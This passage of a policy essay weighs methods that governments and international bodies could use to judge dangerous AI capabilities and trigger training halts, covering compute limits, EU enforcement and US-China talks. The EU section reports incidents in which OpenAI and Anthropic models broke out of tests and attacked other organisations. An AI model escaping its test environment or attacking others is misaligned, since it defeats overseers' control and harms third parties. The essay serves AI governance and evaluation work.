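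The government would be right to reject a simple product of the five rates, because multiplying them assumes that the stages are independent. But evaluators can remove this objection with ordinary testing, by running all five stages on the same targets.

The government could also object to being bound by someone else's probability. This objection is much stronger if the trigger is a credence, which depends on the assessor's prior, than if it is a success rate. For example, the trigger could be that the lower end of a 95% interval for the success rate is above 10%. States can agree on such a rule before they know whose system will meet it first.

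A government could object that the more systems the body tests, the more likely it is to make a wrong finding. Each test has up to a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding against a system whose true rate is exactly 10%. Across twenty such systems, the chance of at least one wrong finding is up to 40%. Requiring a second positive result on fresh targets would reduce that chance to about 1%.

Finally, a government can deny that the body has the right to decide, as Russia did over chemical attacks in Syria, even if it accepts all the evidence. More tests cannot resolve this objection, but states can address it in the agreement by giving the body this power when they join and letting no state block a finding against itself.

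An assessor can use the argument to see where more work would help most. Suppose she is 90% confident that the list is sufficient, 70% confident that the results carry over if it is, and 95% confident that the bound on dependence is right if both hold. The probability that all three hold is about 60%. Making the bound certain would raise this only to about 63%, while increasing the second figure from 70% to 90% would raise it to about 77%.

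### How the methods compare

The table compares the four methods on five questions that a suspicious government would ask.

| Question | Fault tree | Bayesian network | Expert-weighted scoring | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can states fix the rule in advance? | Yes, though new routes may appear later | Yes, if they agree on every table | They can fix the formula but not the judgments | Yes |
| Can another party reproduce the result? | Yes, with the same tree and tests | Yes, with the same tables and tests | Only roughly, because other experts may disagree | Yes, with the same tests |
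| Can a state challenge it point by point? | Yes, at each gate and rate | Yes, but one change can alter the effect of another | Partly, if experts give written reasons | Yes, and there are few points to challenge |
| How far can a biased party move it? | Far, by adding requirements or removing routes | Far, through priors and tables | Far, through the choice of experts | Less, but still through the choice of tasks and targets |
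| Does it work without revealing dangerous details? | Poorly, because the tree is an outline of the attack | Poorly if the nodes describe the attack in detail | Fairly well, if experts meet in private | Fairly well, because it needs only counts of successes |

Bounds do best on most of these questions, but somebody still has to decide which stages to bound, and that requires a tree or at least a list. A government that wanted a low estimate would therefore focus on influencing the tree. Suppose it persuaded the other governments to add five unnecessary requirements, each of which might look like sensible caution. If the system met each one 80% of the time, the five-stage estimate would fall from 0.31 to 0.10 (0.31 × 0.8⁵).

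The prior is the easiest number to dispute in a Bayesian network. Suppose the body halts training at a credence of 0.10. An assessor who starts at 0.05 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2 to reach it, but one who starts at 0.001 needs a ratio of 111. Both can defend their priors because few comparable systems exist. States could agree on a prior in advance, but they would have the same argument while negotiating it.

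A panel's neutrality depends on its members. Suppose nine experts would honestly give credences spread evenly from 0.40 to 0.80, but four of them answer 0 on instructions from their governments. The average could fall from 0.60 to 0.28, but the median could not fall below 0.40, the lowest honest answer. The median is therefore safer when governments nominate the experts, though it fails if five or more of the nine follow such instructions.

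The choice of targets affects every method. In the earlier example with two kinds of targets, the system completed the whole task on 88% of weakly defended targets and 11% of strongly defended ones. A government could argue that either group is the realistic one. The best protection against this is probably for the states to agree on a large list of targets and then draw from it at random.

The hardest problem is that the need for secrecy conflicts with letting other parties check the result. A detailed tree for a biological attack would help someone planning one, and a developer could train its model on published test tasks. If only a few inspectors see the details, other governments have to trust them. Some states have long objected to secret evidence in nuclear inspections.

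The body could partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the tree and the tasks before testing begins. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file would produce a different code. Inspectors from each side could later open the file and check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the rule after seeing the results, though this would not show that the rule was a good one.

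### A combined procedure

The methods have different weaknesses, so a body could use each for the part it does best:

1. Before any tests, the states agree on the tree, the list of targets, the computing budget, the scoring rule and the minimum success rate.
2. Two teams, one of them acceptable to the developer's government, test every stage on targets drawn by lot.
3. The body publishes the range of success rates that the results allow.
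4. Experts who have answered calibration questions estimate how much success the system would lose in real use.
5. If the whole adjusted range is above the minimum, the body orders a halt. If the range includes the minimum, the body orders a temporary pause while the teams run a harmless version of the whole task.

Suppose the two teams each test 20 targets, and the system passes every stage on 7 of one team's targets and 3 of the other's. Chance alone would split ten successes at least this unevenly about 27% of the time, so the difference doesn't prove that the tests are unreliable. The developer's government might still claim that it does, so the teams should agree beforehand on how large a difference would require an investigation.

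Together the teams have 10 successes in 40 attempts, or 25%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 41%, all above the 10% minimum. If the experts think the system would keep 60% of its measured success in real use, the range becomes 8% to 25%, which includes the minimum, and the body orders a pause. If they think it would keep 80%, the bottom of the range stays just above 10% and the body orders a halt. The outcome therefore depends on the experts' discount, and governments would put most of their pressure on that estimate. Measuring the discount on harmless tasks would leave less for the experts to decide.

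During the pause, the teams run the harmless version of the whole task. With 40 runs, they need at least 9 successes to put the lower end of the interval above 10%. A system with a true success rate of 20% would reach that only about 41% of the time. With 200 runs, they need 30 successes, which the same system would reach about 97% of the time. A short pause with few runs would often fail to settle whether the true rate is above 10%.

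The agreement must specify what happens if the pause ends before anyone has established whether the system has the capability. The developer benefits from delay if training resumes automatically, but its rivals benefit if the pause continues until somebody shows that the system lacks the capability. Even a range entirely below the minimum would not fully settle the question, because failures are weaker evidence than successes.

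### Limiting computing power instead

A simpler agreement could avoid most of these disputes by limiting how much computing power developers use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the ban would cover even somewhat smaller runs.

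The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a limit on capabilities would be ideal. But developers learn a system's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. They can estimate how much computing power a training run will use before it begins, and outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips. A developer is also less likely to cross a limit on computing power by accident than a limit on capabilities.

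Past arms treaties give this view some support. Notes to *Article IV* of the draft cite the Washington Naval Treaty, which named the ships that its parties had to scrap, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which allowed each side 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Inspectors could check compliance with such limits largely by counting, without judging what a country could do in a war.

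However, a limit on computing power limits capability only indirectly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would produce a capability that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. They would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, which is much harder to count than chips, and verify the restriction partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

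Negotiators would also have to judge capabilities when they set the limit on computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says nobody knows how much a dangerous system needs, and calls its own figure a gamble. Still, states would argue about this once, during negotiations, rather than each time a developer trained a strong model.

Some of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2024 valued limits on computing power because they are easy to measure and verify, while others thought developers could get around them. But the experts widely agreed that such limits should not by themselves determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. This fits an arrangement in which the body uses computing power to choose which systems to test, and then uses the test results to decide which ones to halt.

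A limit on new training also does little about existing models. The draft would let people keep using models trained before the agreement, even if training took more than 10²⁴ FLOP. This is consistent with its main focus on superintelligence, but a model already in use, such as OpenAI's Astra, may have a narrower dangerous capability like hacking.

The draft still calls for some capability judgments. Under Article IV, if monitoring of an approved run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The article does not define these capabilities or set a standard of proof. The agency could use component tests to fill this gap, because developers must give it saved copies of a model during training if it asks.

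Two features of this power would invite objections. The order can cover a class of training runs, so a developer could lose a run because of what the agency found in someone else's. The agency must also keep information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a treaty violation. A model can become dangerous without its developer breaking any rule, so other governments might never see the evidence for a pause. Vague wording may make the power easier to agree on, but the agency would then have to defend its standard during a dispute.

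### Waiting for a demonstration

Some governments might accept only a demonstration of the whole task, which is a reasonable demand. If a system breaks into a well-defended network while inspectors from both sides watch, nobody has to argue about whether the list of stages was complete or whether the stages were independent. OpenAI's strongest evidence about Astra was also an attack the model carried out from start to finish.

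A demonstration needs few runs when the system is very capable. If the system succeeds on two out of two targets drawn at random, the lower end of the 95% interval for its success rate is 16%, compared with only 2.5% after one success in one run. The random draw is essential because two successes on targets that the testers picked are weak evidence about the other targets.

For many dangerous tasks, though, a demonstration of the full task would have to use a harmless version, and a government could again object that the results do not carry over to the real one. A demonstration also comes late, because by the time a system can complete the task, it may already be in use or someone may have stolen a copy. Component tests can give a warning earlier, while the system still fails at one stage. Governments that would not halt training on component results alone might accept them as a reason to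 run a demonstration.

### What the EU can require

The European Union has gone furthest in giving an international body powers over AI models. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice agree to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk. They can give the estimate in numbers or words, and they set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk. The code has no rule for combining component results, so two developers could reach different conclusions from the same scores.

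Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is a small number to design and run the kind of tests described above for several developers at once.

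The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes what they asked for. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which cites unnamed sources quoted by Bloomberg.

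These requests have already raised a question about the Commission's authority. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal specialists therefore doubt that the Act covers the incidents. It also reports that a Commission official thinks the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If the specialists are right, the Commission could keep a dangerous model out of Europe but could not stop a developer from training it.

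### Joint tests by national institutes

National AI institutes have practised testing the same models together. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports on their third joint exercise. Participants included Britain, Singapore, Japan and the European Commission, but China does not belong to the network that organised it. The participants focused on how to run the tests rather than on what the models could do, so the exercise is useful preparation but provides little evidence of how often two institutes would agree that a model has a dangerous capability.

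A stronger trial would give two institutes the same model, budget and list of targets, and have each publish its finding before seeing the other's. Repeating this with several models would show how much more the institutes disagree than they would by chance. Ideally, at least one institute's government would want a particular answer, because a real determination would have to withstand that pressure.

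### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement to halt advanced AI training could hardly work without the US and China, the two countries that lead its development. In September 2026 they agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Running tests jointly would require much more trust, but the two governments could start by comparing their methods on harmless tasks.

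After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A capability trigger would need far more detail than either government has yet put in writing.

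Trump's position is unsettled. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but after the September summit he also said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

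The two governments held a first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A body with permanent technical staff might last longer, since its work would depend less on who was in office.

Component tests could have a more modest use in the warning channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system for reporting incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

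Notifying another government is much less disruptive than halting training, so the threshold for it can be much lower. If a needless alert is a hundredth as bad as a missed one, a government should send an alert whenever it puts the probability of the full capability above about 0.01. The channel currently covers incidents, but the governments could extend it to test results, such as a model passing every stage of an agreed task when each stage starts from a prepared state. Neither side would have to accept that the model had the full capability, and both would learn how often such alerts were right before anyone proposed using the same tests to halt training.
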